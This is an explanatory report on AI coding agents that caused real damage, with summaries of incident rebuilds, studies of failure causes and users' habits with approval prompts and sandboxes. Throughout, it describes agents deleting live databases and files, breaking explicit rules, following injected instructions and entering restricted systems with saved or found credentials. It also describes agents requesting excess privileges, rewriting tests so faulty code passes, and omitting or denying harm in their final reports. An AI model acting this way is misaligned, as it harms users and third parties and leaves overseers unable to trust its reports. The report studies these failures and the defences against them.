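Amazon's best argument is that a person or any other tool with the same permissions could have done the same damage. By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts, so somebody must have given it more freedom than usual. Amazon has since required a second person to review access to production, which helps whether a person or a tool is making the change. Permissions are also easier to check in advance than a model's choices, which may differ each time it runs.

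However, this argument shows only that a person could have made the mistake. An engineer with the same permissions might have been much less inclined to fix a fault by deleting the whole environment. Amazon's internal report on the cause might help settle this, but the company hasn't published it. Amazon also sells Kiro, so it has a reason to prefer an explanation that clears the product.

Owners who blame the agent can point to instructions it broke. Jason Lemkin had told Replit's agent many times to change nothing without permission, and Jer Crane's project rules prohibited Cursor's agent from guessing. If a human contractor had wiped a client's database after such instructions, few people would accept the excuse that the client's password gave too much access. Companies that sell agents also advertise their ability to work alone, which requires access.

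The owners' case is weaker when it depends on the agent's own admission of fault. Wang and colleagues found that the agent's final message left out or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful test sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash, and in 18 of 49 with GPT-5.6-luna. If an agent often fails to report what it did, its explanation of why it did it is weak evidence. Owners also have a reason to play down their own part, since they usually chose what the agent could access.

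Each of these incidents happened once, and nobody can rerun the December one with a different model in Kiro or narrower permissions for its engineer. But researchers can build a copy of the situation, change one thing and see whether the harm still happens.

### Rebuilding an incident without its hazard

Wang and colleagues studied 96 incidents in an experiment called ROGUE-AI. They treated each incident report as a claim that a particular hazard makes an agent with a certain task do a certain kind of harm more often. To test the claim, they built two offline copies of the surroundings, one with the hazard and one, called the matched control, that was meant to differ only in lacking it. The same models then worked on the same task in both. The harm rate is the share of finished sessions that end in harm.

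*Effect of the hazard = harm rate with the hazard − harm rate without it*

The researchers add or remove the hazard themselves, so the experiment is better evidence of cause than a comparison of real companies, because companies with badly arranged databases may also choose worse agents or supervise them less.

In the Replit rebuild, the agent's standing instructions include a code freeze, and a user reports that the search for executives in a demo app is broken. According to a project file, the tests share the live database. The tests begin by recreating the table of executives, so running them to check a repair wipes the live records. The control has the same freeze, bug and reason to run the tests, but its tests use a temporary database. After each session, a program checks whether the live records are still there, without relying on the agent's own report.

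The models wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. This supports the claim that a shared database can lead to such a deletion.

Several checks come before the real test. A scripted reckless agent must cause the harm when the hazard is present but not in any control, and a scripted careful agent must avoid it. Code compares the two copies' files, tools and prompts. A model from a different company than the builder's checks that ordinary work on the task leads to the hazard, and that nobody has added a rule, hint or pressure that isn't in the incident report.

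AI agents did most of the building as well as the reviewing, so Wang and colleagues also tested how much the builder mattered. They had another model rebuild 11 incidents from the written records, without seeing the first versions. The totals were similar, with harm in 11 of 30 sessions for the new versions and 11 of 33 for the old. But 5 of the 11 incidents repeated in one version and not the other. The totals are therefore more trustworthy than the result for any single incident, which can depend heavily on how the test was built.

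### How often the models repeated the harm

The researchers rebuilt some incidents more than once, for a total of 108 rebuilds. They ran five models from four companies, generally three times each in every version of each rebuild. GPT-5.6-luna caused harm in 64 of 357 sessions with the hazard (17.9%) and in 1 of 549 control sessions (0.2%), so the hazards raised its rate of harm by about 18 percentage points.

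That figure is an average over all the rebuilds. In the Replit rebuild, GPT-5.6-luna wiped nothing in its 6 main sessions or in 60 repeat sessions, so other models did all the damage there.

The next table shows harm rates for all five models. The last three columns cover sessions with a hazard in three groups of rebuilds: 10 in which the agent acted on the wrong target, such as the wrong database or folder, 8 in which it broke an explicit rule, and 43 in which it followed instructions from an untrusted source, as in prompt injection.

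| Model | All rebuilds, with the hazard | All rebuilds, controls | Wrong target | Broke a rule | Untrusted instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 18% | 0% | 21% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 25% | 0% | 17% | 0% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% | 1% | 18% | 23% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 1% | 21% | 23% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 0% | 21% | 30% | 28% |

In each of these sessions, ordinary work brought the agent close to a hazard that had already caused trouble somewhere, so the range of 18% to 33% is not the rate at which agents do harm in everyday sessions.

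Wang and colleagues also report reproducing the harm in 89% of the rebuilds, but that figure includes more than the main runs. In the main runs, at least one of the five models caused harm in 57 of the 108 rebuilds, or 53%. The researchers then tried older and weaker models on the other 51, and these repeated the harm in 23 without any change to the rebuild. Another 16 produced harm after the researchers adjusted them, for instance by giving the agent more turns or adding a product detail missing from the first version.

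Twelve rebuilds never produced the harm, including one version of the Kiro deletion. In another version of that deletion, GPT-5.6-luna left the environment alone in all 30 repeat sessions. These results don't clear Kiro, because the public reports describe hardly anything that came before the deletion. The rebuild relied on guesses about what the agent had been told and what it had seen, and the missing details may be what led Kiro to delete the environment. The experiment therefore doesn't settle the dispute between Amazon and the Financial Times.

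Where the models did cause harm, the result was usually repeatable. Wang and colleagues ran 15 well-known rebuilds another 30 times each with GPT-5.6-luna. Harm recurred in every rebuild where this model had caused it before and appeared in no others. None of the 600 repeat control sessions produced harm. The rates were less certain. In a rebuild about unapproved wiki edits, 1 of the original 3 sessions was harmful, compared with 12 of the 30 repeats.

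### What the 2% leaves out

Harm rates vary widely between rebuilds and between models. Wang and colleagues calculated that differences between rebuilds account for 75% of this variation, differences between types of cause for 18%, and differences between models for 2%. (The 18% is probably part of the 75%, because every rebuild belongs to some type of cause.) They conclude that whether an incident repeats depends mostly on the environment and the task.

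The 2% is weaker support for Amazon's position than it seems, because a factor's share depends on how much the researchers let that factor vary. Suppose five experienced drivers each drive 108 roads, some dry and some icy. The roads will explain most of the crashes. If a learner replaces one of the drivers, the drivers' share goes up, even though the roads are the same.

ROGUE-AI covered many different kinds of incidents, chosen for their hazards, but its five main models were all fairly recent and capable. The choice of model clearly matters when weaker models are included, since only they repeated the original mistake in 23 of the rebuilt incidents. In one of the original incidents, an agent mistakenly sent away about $441,000 in cryptocurrency. None of the five main models repeated that mistake, but the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B did. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a newer model, did somewhat better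 than the five.

A figure like the 2% normally reflects only the differences between the models' averages, which can miss large differences on particular hazards. For example, one model might always cause harm when faced with the first of two hazards and never with the second, while another model does the reverse. Both would have an average harm rate of 50%, so the models' share of the variation would be zero, even though the choice of model would determine the outcome for each hazard. The real results are less extreme, but the five models did split on 39 of the 108 rebuilds. Their harm rates ranged only from 17% to 21% for wrong targets, but from 0% to 28% for untrusted instructions, so a company whose agent reads mail from strangers has good reason to care which model it uses.

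Even the models' average rates of harm differ by more than a reader would expect from the "2%" figure. In 1,000 sessions like these, GPT-5.6-luna would cause harm about 180 times and DeepSeek-V4-Flash about 330 times.

The calculation also can't detect a weakness that all the models share. If all five make the same foolish mistake every time, there is no difference between them to attribute to the model. In 18 rebuilds, all five caused harm that was avoidable in principle, since the scripted careful agent avoided it. Owners who blame the agent have in mind a comparison with a competent person, but no human engineers attempted the tasks, so it's unclear how such a person would have done.

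Some of the 75% may also come from the builders' decisions, such as how prominently a file mentions the shared database, because two versions of the same incident often gave different results.

The finding about the controls still holds. Without the hazard, all five models did almost no harm. A company that can remove a hazard should do so first, because the fix will still work when the company changes models. That is a good reason to accept Amazon's remedy, but it doesn't show that Kiro behaved well. Most of the harm required both a hazard and a model that failed to avoid it, so the blame can't be split between them by percentage.

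### What went wrong at the harmful step

Comparing whole sessions shows that the hazard matters, but not why the agent took the harmful step. To find out why, Wang and colleagues stopped each of 208 harmful sessions just before its first harmful step. They had the same model choose the next step again five times with nothing changed, and then again with a single edit. One edit removed the task's request for the step, or the pressure to take it. Others put a warning about the hazard into an earlier tool output, repeated a rule in the user's message, or removed text that an outsider had written.

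An edit counted as a cause if it at least halved the harm and a neutral note of the same length did not. The difference also had to be too large to be likely by chance in five repeats. By this test, 118 of the 208 sessions had at least one cause, and 62 had more than one.

In 94 of those 118 sessions, the task had asked for the step, the agent had never seen the hazard, or both. A user may ask for a step without wanting its consequences, as when they ask an agent to install an add-on without knowing that it is malicious and will steal data. The agent then follows the request too literally, but a human assistant might well have done the same.

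The label "never saw the hazard" means that a plain warning, either early in the session or just before the step, would have halved the harm. It can apply even when the agent had read something that should have made it suspicious, which was often the case. A separate review covered 164 harmful sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In 64 of them (39%), an earlier tool output had shown the hazard, for instance in a list of files with a size of zero bytes. The agent didn't name the hazard before acting in any of the 164 sessions, though in 15 it quoted the evidence without treating it as a risk.

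When a model lacks information, the fault lies partly with its surroundings and partly with the model. A better-labelled database would have helped, and so would a model that understood what an empty file might mean.

In another 42 sessions, the model kept taking the harmful step, and no edit halved the harm, not even a warning right before the step. The model is much easier to blame in these sessions. Two models account for 37 of them: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 22 of its 49 harmful sessions, and Gemini 3.5 Flash, with 15 of its 49. GPT-5.6-luna had none. The models otherwise made many of the same mistakes, but this large difference means better information would help some agents far more than others.

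Only 14 sessions were rare slips, meaning the model usually chose a safe step when it tried again. The test did not explain the other 34.

### The same mistakes in shipped products

ROGUE-AI ran every model in the same simple harness. Real products have their own instructions, tools and rules for when to stop, so Wang and colleagues also tested two real coding products, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6-sol and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each agent ran three times on each of ten scenarios that recreated destructive actions.

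Both products repeated one of the ten incidents every time. It involves iCloud, Apple's online storage, which can save space on a computer by keeping a file online and leaving an empty placeholder in the folder. A user had asked Anthropic's agent Cowork to reorganise documents stored this way. The agent copied the placeholders and then deleted the originals, destroying the user's files. The mistake is hard to catch because a placeholder can pass the user's own check that the copy is correct.

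Both the surroundings and the model seem to matter here. Two products from rival companies made the same mistake in all six sessions, and neither lost a file in the control, which suggests that the surroundings contributed. But Claude Sonnet 5.5 no longer made the mistake in the researchers' own harness, though the placeholders were as misleading as before, so a better model can evidently avoid it.

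The products caused no harm in the other nine rebuilds. In the Replit rebuild, both products asked for permission because of the code freeze, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6 had wiped the records in one of its three sessions in the researchers' harness. Perhaps Claude Code's own instructions made the model more careful, but one session is not enough to show this.

Three sessions per rebuild are also too few to call a product safe. An agent that makes a certain mistake in one session out of three will avoid it in all three sessions about 30% of the time. The ten rebuilds covered only destructive actions. Both products ran unattended with their approval prompts switched off, so the test doesn't show how well the prompts work.

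### The Hugging Face and Medicare rebuilds

The two OpenAI incidents of June and July 2026 raise the same question differently, because the agents entered systems their users didn't own.

The Hugging Face rebuild covers only the beginning of the incident. In OpenAI's cyber evaluation, agents with an impossible task had started coordinating on a message board that nobody had assigned to them. Wang and colleagues gave 70 agents, all running Claude Haiku 4.5, separate workspaces on an offline network. Half of them couldn't finish because someone else had mistakenly received their decryption key. When one line in a configuration file listed a message board, 11 of these 35 agents posted requests for their key, the first of them 62 seconds after the run began. When the same line listed a read-only copy of some files instead, none of the 70 agents posted, although the board was still running.

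One line of text was therefore enough to start the coordination. But asking colleagues for a missing key is fairly innocent, and none was shared in the rebuild. The serious part of the real incident came later, when agents left their test environment and attacked another company. The researchers couldn't rebuild that step because it depended on weaknesses in OpenAI's systems.

In the Medicare rebuild, the five models entered a restricted area of a statistics portal in 14 of 15 sessions, and in none of the 30 control sessions. They got in with a sign-in already saved in the browser.

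OpenAI describes the access differently. Its September account, which Gibson (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, does not mention a saved sign-in. OpenAI wrote that the model "discovered a way to gain non-public access", ran commands, and retrieved internal files and credentials. It had earlier told Services Australia by email that the access needed no private account or password, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

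In both the rebuild and the incident, an agent looks for a statistic, can't find it and goes where it shouldn't. But the agent in the rebuild used a saved sign-in, while OpenAI's model found its own way in. The 14 of 15 result is therefore good evidence that current models will use whatever access is available, but weak evidence that they would have broken into the real portal. OpenAI's agent also ran on an experimental model without the company's full safeguards, and none of the five tested models can stand in for it. For the case, Wang and colleagues cite a news story from September 24, four days before OpenAI published its account, and they acknowledge that they had to reconstruct the mechanism where a report gave none.

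The portal may have been partly at fault too. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had found a way around blocks that kept refusing its requests. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reported on September 25 that archived code from the site seemed to send visitors to a section that needed no login. If so, the agent might have gone only where the portal sent it. OpenAI's later account makes this less convincing, because an open page could explain how the agent read some statistics but doesn't obviously explain why it ran commands and took credentials.

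Other evidence suggests that the behaviour wasn't specific to one badly configured website. Martin describes an analysis by Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, which found that agents given ordinary searches for data had used real attack techniques against several other sites in May and June, including a university's digital library. Transluce linked the activity to groups of agents that others had already attributed to OpenAI, and OpenAI replied that much of the activity overlapped with cases in its own review. If the attribution is right, the agents behaved similarly on unrelated websites, which suggests that the model or its training is at fault. The harness could also be responsible, since the agents may all have used the same one.

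### Causes in the 290 reports about files

The harness is the part of the surroundings that ROGUE-AI mostly held constant. Zhong and colleagues studied it directly, using 290 reports about coding agents and files. They sorted the causes under the model, the harness and the user, and a report could have several causes.

| Where the cause lay | Reports | Forms it took |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 168 (58%) | Took a wrong action (130), didn't follow instructions (56), followed planted text (21) |
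| Harness | 218 (75%) | Safeguards failed (147), access policy was too rigid (130) |
| User | 105 (36%) | Approved everything automatically (80), approved a request that didn't show its effect (31) |

(The 75% for the harness has nothing to do with the 75% in ROGUE-AI, which is a share of variation and not of incidents.)

The three totals add up to 491, or about 1.7 per report. The totals for the model and the harness alone add up to 386 (168 plus 218), so at least 96 of the 290 reports must have had causes in both.

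In one of the reports, the agent, the user and the product's design all share the fault. A person using Cursor wanted the agent to clean up some duplicate files, but the product's delete protection got in the way and had no convenient way to allow only a small cleanup. The user turned the protection off, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project, far more than anybody wanted.

In 76 reports the model pursued the wrong goal, for instance by changing a test so that faulty code would pass. In 50 it understood the goal but went too far, as when an agent looking for one file in a project searched the user's whole home directory. In 27 it used a tool incorrectly. Better access limits could contain all of these mistakes, but they wouldn't make the agent do what the user had asked.

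The reports attribute more failures to the harness than to the model, but the difference is less meaningful than it looks. The 83 reports of weaknesses with no demonstrated effect probably describe gaps in a product's safeguards, which count as harness faults. Most of the reports are also GitHub issues, where users complain to the people who maintain the product and can change its harness.

This study uses "cause" in a weaker sense than ROGUE-AI does. The researchers read 100 reports to define their labels, had an agent label all 290, and reviewed its work by hand. They didn't remove each suspected cause to see whether the harm went away. A safeguard that failed to stop a deletion counts as a cause, even if the model initiated the deletion.

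The study also has no separate category for hazards such as a shared database or a key with too many permissions. Its list of causes includes the person who set up the surroundings only if that person was also the user. ROGUE-AI has the opposite gap, since it varied the hazards but ran almost everything in one harness. Its 2% for models therefore can't be compared with the 168 reports in which Zhong and colleagues found a cause in the model.

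Even the line between model and harness is partly a matter of convention. Zhong and colleagues class an agent's failure to follow an instruction as a model failure. But in 28 reports, the harness had dropped the instruction when it shortened the record of a long session. They note themselves that no model can follow a rule that is no longer in its prompt. These cases could just as reasonably be classed as harness failures.

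## Why do people give agents more access than is safe?

People who remove an agent's safeguards often know that it's risky. In Claude Code, one option for turning off the approval prompts is named "dangerously-skip-permissions". Yet Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions start with the prompts bypassed. In Zhong and colleagues' study of 290 file reports, automatic approval contributed to 80, and prompts that didn't show an action's effect contributed to 31.

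### Prompts that interrupt without informing

An approval prompt stops the agent until somebody answers. Claude Code's original default was to ask before every file write and every command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says this is safe but prevents users from starting a large task and walking away. Besides spending time clicking, users have to stay at the screen between prompts.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about these requests and then surveyed 115 others. One interviewee said that prompts defeat the point of being faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Running several agents at once makes this worse. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* often has three or four sessions open in parallel, and if each stopped for approval, the engineer would do little except respond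 to requests.

Many permission prompts are uninformative because they show a command and leave the user to work out its effect. Zhong and colleagues describe a Codex user who asked the agent to replace one word in a file. The prompt showed a single line of code that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and then searched the file for both words. It also included an option to stop asking about that editing command in future. Codex could have told the user in plain English that the command would change one word in one file.

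A short command can be just as opaque. A request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it also approves whatever the script contains, and reading the prompt carefully reveals hardly any of that.

People seem to review an agent's actions more closely when they have something concrete to inspect. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about seven types of action, including running destructive commands and reading secret files. Developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line displays of what changed) approved four of the seven types without close review less often. General care with code made no such difference. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference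 small enough to be chance.

### How often people say yes

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to the company's August 2026 figures. These rates don't prove approval fatigue, the habit of accepting prompts unread because there are too many. If 97% of requests were harmless, a perfectly attentive user would also accept 97% of them.

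Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests they are willing to say no. The comparison is imperfect, though, because users may reject a safe plan that isn't what they wanted, but they rarely have a reason to refuse a harmless command.

A controlled experiment paid for by Anthropic provides better evidence. In it, 1,053 professional testers worked on coding tasks with an agent. Once per session, the text of an approval prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The decline is consistent with fatigue, but most testers failed to refuse the command even when they were fresh.

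The testers knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful, but they were working in a test environment and had no data of their own to lose. Anthropic published the result to justify replacing manual approval with an automatic check, so it had a reason to welcome a low figure. Even if real users caught three times as many such commands, they would still miss more than half.

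Developers describe themselves only slightly more favourably. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of those who answered the questions on permissions said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time. Wu and colleagues found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Neither sample is representative, and people probably underreport habits they aren't proud of.

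Experienced users are more likely to let an agent act without approving each step. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Some of this increase may be selection, since people who dislike letting an agent run freely may never reach 750 sessions.

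In the same records, experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that users don't simply grow careless. (A turn is one stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.) Anthropic interprets this as a change in strategy, from checking each step beforehand to watching the agent and stepping in.

Watching works for a task that is drifting in the wrong direction, but it works badly for a deletion that takes nine seconds, as the one at PocketOS did. Most interruptions also seem to have little to do with safety. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Similarly, Wu and colleagues found that 65% of their respondents stepped in because an agent had misunderstood the task, but only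 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

### Sandboxes that get in the way

A sandbox could spare users most of these decisions, because an agent that can't reach anything valuable doesn't need permission for every step. But ordinary work often requires access to things outside the sandbox. Anthropic describes its own sandbox as safe but "high-maintenance", since each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires the network breaks the isolation.

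Zhong and colleagues classed 41 of their 290 reports as cases where a sandbox was poorly suited to the work. Some sandboxes stopped the agent from running a project's tests, building the program or using the graphics processor. The harness then typically offered to run the failed command again without the sandbox. After enough of these offers, users turned the sandbox off for good. The 41 reports also include sandboxes that stayed on but failed to protect the files inside them, so not all of them describe users turning the sandbox off.

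A sandbox meant to reduce the number of permission prompts can end up producing more of them, and may also make each one more dangerous to accept. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82.2% of respondents said they were more likely to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment, and three interviewees said they paid less attention there. This is sensible while the sandbox is on, but a request to leave it needs careful reading, and the user has by then got used to feeling protected.

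### Broad permissions and fast defaults

Developers who only want to get started tend to give an agent too much access because the problems take longer to appear. If the agent's key grants too little access, the agent fails within minutes and the developer has to fix it. When the key grants too much, everything works and nobody sees the mistake until the agent misuses the extra access.

Several products make it easier to issue a broad key than a narrow one, though no one seems to have measured how much longer a narrow key takes. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway admitted that this was true of its process for creating tokens. Salerno and colleagues note that agents mostly have to rely on the operating system's permissions, which weren't designed to make such fine distinctions. In their survey, 56.1% of respondents wanted finer controls.

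Claude Code users can write rules that let certain commands run without asking for approval. By June 2026, 49.5% of people actively using its command-line version had written at least one. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command. Another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits nearly as much. If these are shares of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that removed most of the protection. Anthropic says that many people wrote such rules for convenience. Allowing everything that starts with "python" is much quicker than listing each script an agent might need.

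Agents take the same shortcut. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and Claude requested a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. An automatic check blocked the request.

Default settings matter because many people never change them. Zhong and colleagues compared the defaults of six products. The defaults shown here cover the commands an agent runs and the edits it makes with the product's own file tools.

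| Product | Edits to files in the project | Sandbox for commands |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks first | Off unless the user turns it on |
| Gemini CLI | Asks first | Off unless the user turns it on |
| VS Code Copilot | Asks first | Off unless the user turns it on |
| Codex | Allows them | On, but can offer to rerun a command outside |
| Cursor | Allows them | On, but can offer to rerun a command outside |
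| OpenCode | Allows them | None |

None of the six both asked before editing and confined the agent's commands from the start. Each company presumably judged that new users would put up with one source of friction but not two.

However, cautious defaults don't last long when they get in the way. Claude Code's default was among the strictest, and 62% of its users have at some point either bypassed its permission prompts or told it not to ask again about commands. Most of the people who exposed their OpenClaw assistants to the internet had also changed a safer default. Claude Code has since changed its default, so that from August 14, 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans let a second AI model judge risky actions instead of asking the user.

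### When nothing goes wrong

Shortcuts usually work, so an organisation can relax a safety rule, get away with it, and gradually come to treat the relaxed version as normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalisation of deviance" for this process. The concept is best known as a partial explanation for the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger has applied the idea of the normalization of deviance to AI. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes his argument that companies let unreliable model outputs trigger consequential actions, and that vendors and users then drop human oversight "because 'it worked last time.'" Rehberger argues that they mistake the absence of a successful attack for security. He was writing mainly about attackers, but the reasoning applies at least as well to accidents.

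A year without accidents is weak evidence that an agent is safe. If an agent with broad access has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying something important on any working day, about 80% of its users will see no accident over 220 working days. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, about 98% will see none. A developer who has had a year without accidents can't tell which of these agents they have, though one is ten times as dangerous as the other.

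Developers' own accounts fit this pattern. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees was quite worried about permissions at first but noticed that the requests were all similar, and said, "So after that, I stopped caring". In the survey, 31.8% said they watch an agent less closely once it has proved reliable. Some of that trust is reasonable, because a run of good results is evidence about everyday mistakes such as broken code, but it is much weaker evidence about rare disasters.

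One interviewee became more cautious after reading "horror stories" about other people's disasters, but the larger survey showed the opposite pattern. Wu and colleagues found that 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a concerning practice involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents.

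Knowing about incidents seems unlikely to make people reckless. Developers who are less careful with agents may run into more bad practice, since the question also covered problems such as passwords left in generated code. Still, the result casts doubt on the hope that awareness alone will make people read their prompts.

### What a prompt has to save

Whether ignoring a safeguard is foolish depends on what the safeguard costs. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that experts who give security advice usually count its benefits and treat the user's time as free. He proposed a stricter test, under which advice is worth following only if

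*cost of following it < cut in the chance of harm × size of the harm*

If an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses 10 hours cleaning up, the average loss is six minutes per user per year. A precaution that takes every user more than about one second a day therefore takes more time than it saves, even if it works perfectly.

The same test works for approval prompts. Suppose a developer gets 100 prompts a day and takes ten seconds to read each one. That takes nearly 17 minutes a day, or about 61 hours over 220 working days. If the accident they fear would make them lose 300 hours, the prompts save time overall only if they cut the yearly chance of that accident by more than about 20 percentage points (61/300). If the chance was only 5% to begin with, even prompts that prevented every such accident would save an average of 15 hours a year, far less than the 61 hours they take.

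Now suppose the developer's customers would lose ten times as much, or 3,000 hours. Counting everyone's losses, the prompts are worthwhile if they cut the risk by about 2 percentage points. Careful reading could achieve that, and society would be much better off. But the developer still bears only the original 300 hours, so answering the prompts still isn't worth the developer's time.

The example also shows that prompts are worth the time only if people catch enough dangerous commands. If the developer caught only 13.6% of them, as the testers in Anthropic's study did, the prompts would cut a 5% risk by less than 1 percentage point. That wouldn't justify the hours spent, even counting the customers' losses. With ten prompts a day instead of 100, the developer would spend only about 6 hours a year on them, and a 2-point cut in risk would justify that time even counting only the developer's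 own losses. The calculation leaves out the inconvenience of having to stay at the desk, which is a further reason to avoid frequent prompts.

### Careless users or bad design?

*Users Are Not the Enemy* (Adams and Sasse, 1999), a study of passwords, found that employees who broke security rules often did so because the rules clashed with their work. The study collected 139 questionnaires and interviewed 30 people at two companies. One employee wrote the password down because of being "forced into changing it every month", although the policy was intended to make passwords safer. The study challenged the view that users are careless and need more training or stricter rules.

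Adams and Sasse also found that people who had to get around one pointless rule began to see the others as pointless too. Most staff took security seriously where they could see a real threat.

Developers seem to ration their attention with agents rather than being generally careless. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 56.1% would never grant full administrative access. Reading secrets and other sensitive files was the type of action that Wu and colleagues' respondents were least likely to approve without checking, at 21%. People who didn't care probably wouldn't make these distinctions. A prompt for every command uses up their limited attention.

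Herley also suggests that users understand their real risks better than experts do, but this applies less well to agents. He could estimate the average loss from the attacks he studied. Phishing, for instance, cost American internet users about 33 cents each per year, and banks usually refunded it. Nobody has a comparable figure for agents, so neither users nor experts can say whether the risk of a serious accident is nearer to 20% a year or to 0.02%. Adams and Sasse found that employees' ideas about threats were often "wildly inaccurate" because nobody had explained the threats to them. One manager didn't think hacking was a problem, having never seen any, and a developer who has used an agent for a year without trouble is in much the same position.

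The other weakness is that a choice can be sensible for the user and bad for everybody else. One of Adams and Sasse's interviewees used colleagues' passwords for certain transactions so that, if something went wrong, "they get it in the neck, not you". Developers who skip prompts rarely mean to shift risk onto other people, but they can still do so. When PocketOS lost its database, car rental firms spent the weekend without their bookings.

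In Wu and colleagues' most worrying result, the 65 respondents who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm were more likely than other developers to approve actions without close review. This was true for six of the seven types of action. If people took more care when others could be harmed, these respondents should have reviewed actions more closely than other developers did. Unread prompts are probably better explained as a sensible response to bad design, but that does not excuse giving an agent unrestricted access to a system on which other people depend.

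### Deadlines and sales

Developers at work don't fully control their own time, so they may be willing to check an agent's actions but not have the hours to do it. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees said that when a delivery is due in three hours, "I'm not going to read anything." The interviewee tests the result afterwards and ships it if it works. Another often approves requests without much thought when rushing to finish something. Of the survey respondents, 42.1% sometimes cut short or skip their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information.

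Companies that sell agents also have a reason to reduce approval prompts. Anthropic advertises that, among business customers who adopted its automatic check, users of the check submit about 25% more code changes for review. Those who switch may be more productive anyway, so the check may not have caused the whole difference, but a manager could infer from the figure how much prompts might be slowing work. Anthropic also says that its check stops more dangerous commands than users do. If so, the more convenient option is also the safer one. A vendor would have a harder choice if its safer option slowed customers down.

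Pricing can encourage people to choose the riskier option. Until August 2026, Claude Code customers paid for the extra text that the automatic check processed, but they avoided that charge if they bypassed all checks. Anthropic has since dropped the charge for most plans.

Some employers adopt these settings for everyone at once. Garner Health made the automatic check the default for all 550 of its employees. Gusto, which makes payroll software, adopted it because its engineers were bypassing permission checks entirely to avoid the prompts. Both cases come from Anthropic's marketing, which is unlikely to feature a customer who regretted the change. They also show companies replacing one safeguard with another, not ordering staff to work without any.

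Colleagues of the engineer who ran parallel sessions hated "babysitting" the prompts, but the company's security and legal teams considered skipping them too dangerous to allow. The engineer began building a tool that sent only sensitive requests to a person, then shelved it when Anthropic released its own version. The engineer now uses the automatic check for all coding, but goes back to approving each action by hand when the agent reviews a colleague's code.

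## Which limits on access work, and what do they cost?

Most limits on access work even when the model chooses badly and nobody reads the approval prompts. This matters because agents do much of their damage with access they already have. In the catalogue by Wang and colleagues, 23 of the 72 incidents with real-world harm happened because the agent acted on the wrong target, such as the wrong database. Another 21 came from unchecked authority, where the agent took a drastic step that a human workplace would normally restrict or require someone to confirm.

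Wang and colleagues also tested defences in ROGUE-AI, their offline rebuilds of reported incidents. They ran about half of the rebuilds with one to three defences taken from the incident's report or the vendor's fix. The table shows how many sessions still ended in harm.

| Model | Tool-level checks | Confirmation by a simulated user | Data tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 3 of 144 | 0 of 27 | 0 of 27 |
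| GPT-5.6-sol | 6 of 154 | 0 of 27 | 0 of 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 of 144 | 0 of 27 | 0 of 27 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5 of 144 | 0 of 27 | 0 of 27 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5 of 144 | 0 of 27 | 0 of 27 |

Tool-level checks are rules that software applies to an action before carrying it out. Here they included narrow credentials, lists of allowed or forbidden actions, and spending caps. The published totals don't show which worked best.

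With defences, the same models caused harm in 2% to 5% of sessions, a large improvement on the 18% to 33% without them. But the researchers chose the defences knowing what had gone wrong, whereas an owner has to choose them before an accident. Some of the rebuilds with defences may also have rarely caused harm even without them.

Checks on the form of an action worked less well when the researchers reworded the action. Harm then occurred in 10% to 43% of sessions, depending on the model.

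### Separate production credentials

An agent that works on a test copy of a system needs credentials only for that copy. If the production credentials belong to an account the agent can't use, any command it sends to the production database will fail at login, so nobody has to predict which commands it might run.

Separate credentials protect live data only if the tests and the live site use separate databases. In the Replit rebuild they shared one, so any credential that let the agent run the tests also let it wipe the live records. Separate credentials also don't protect files on the user's own computer, where the agent usually has the user's privileges. And they can't help when the agent's job is to change production, as it was for Alexey Grigorev's agent at DataTalks.Club.

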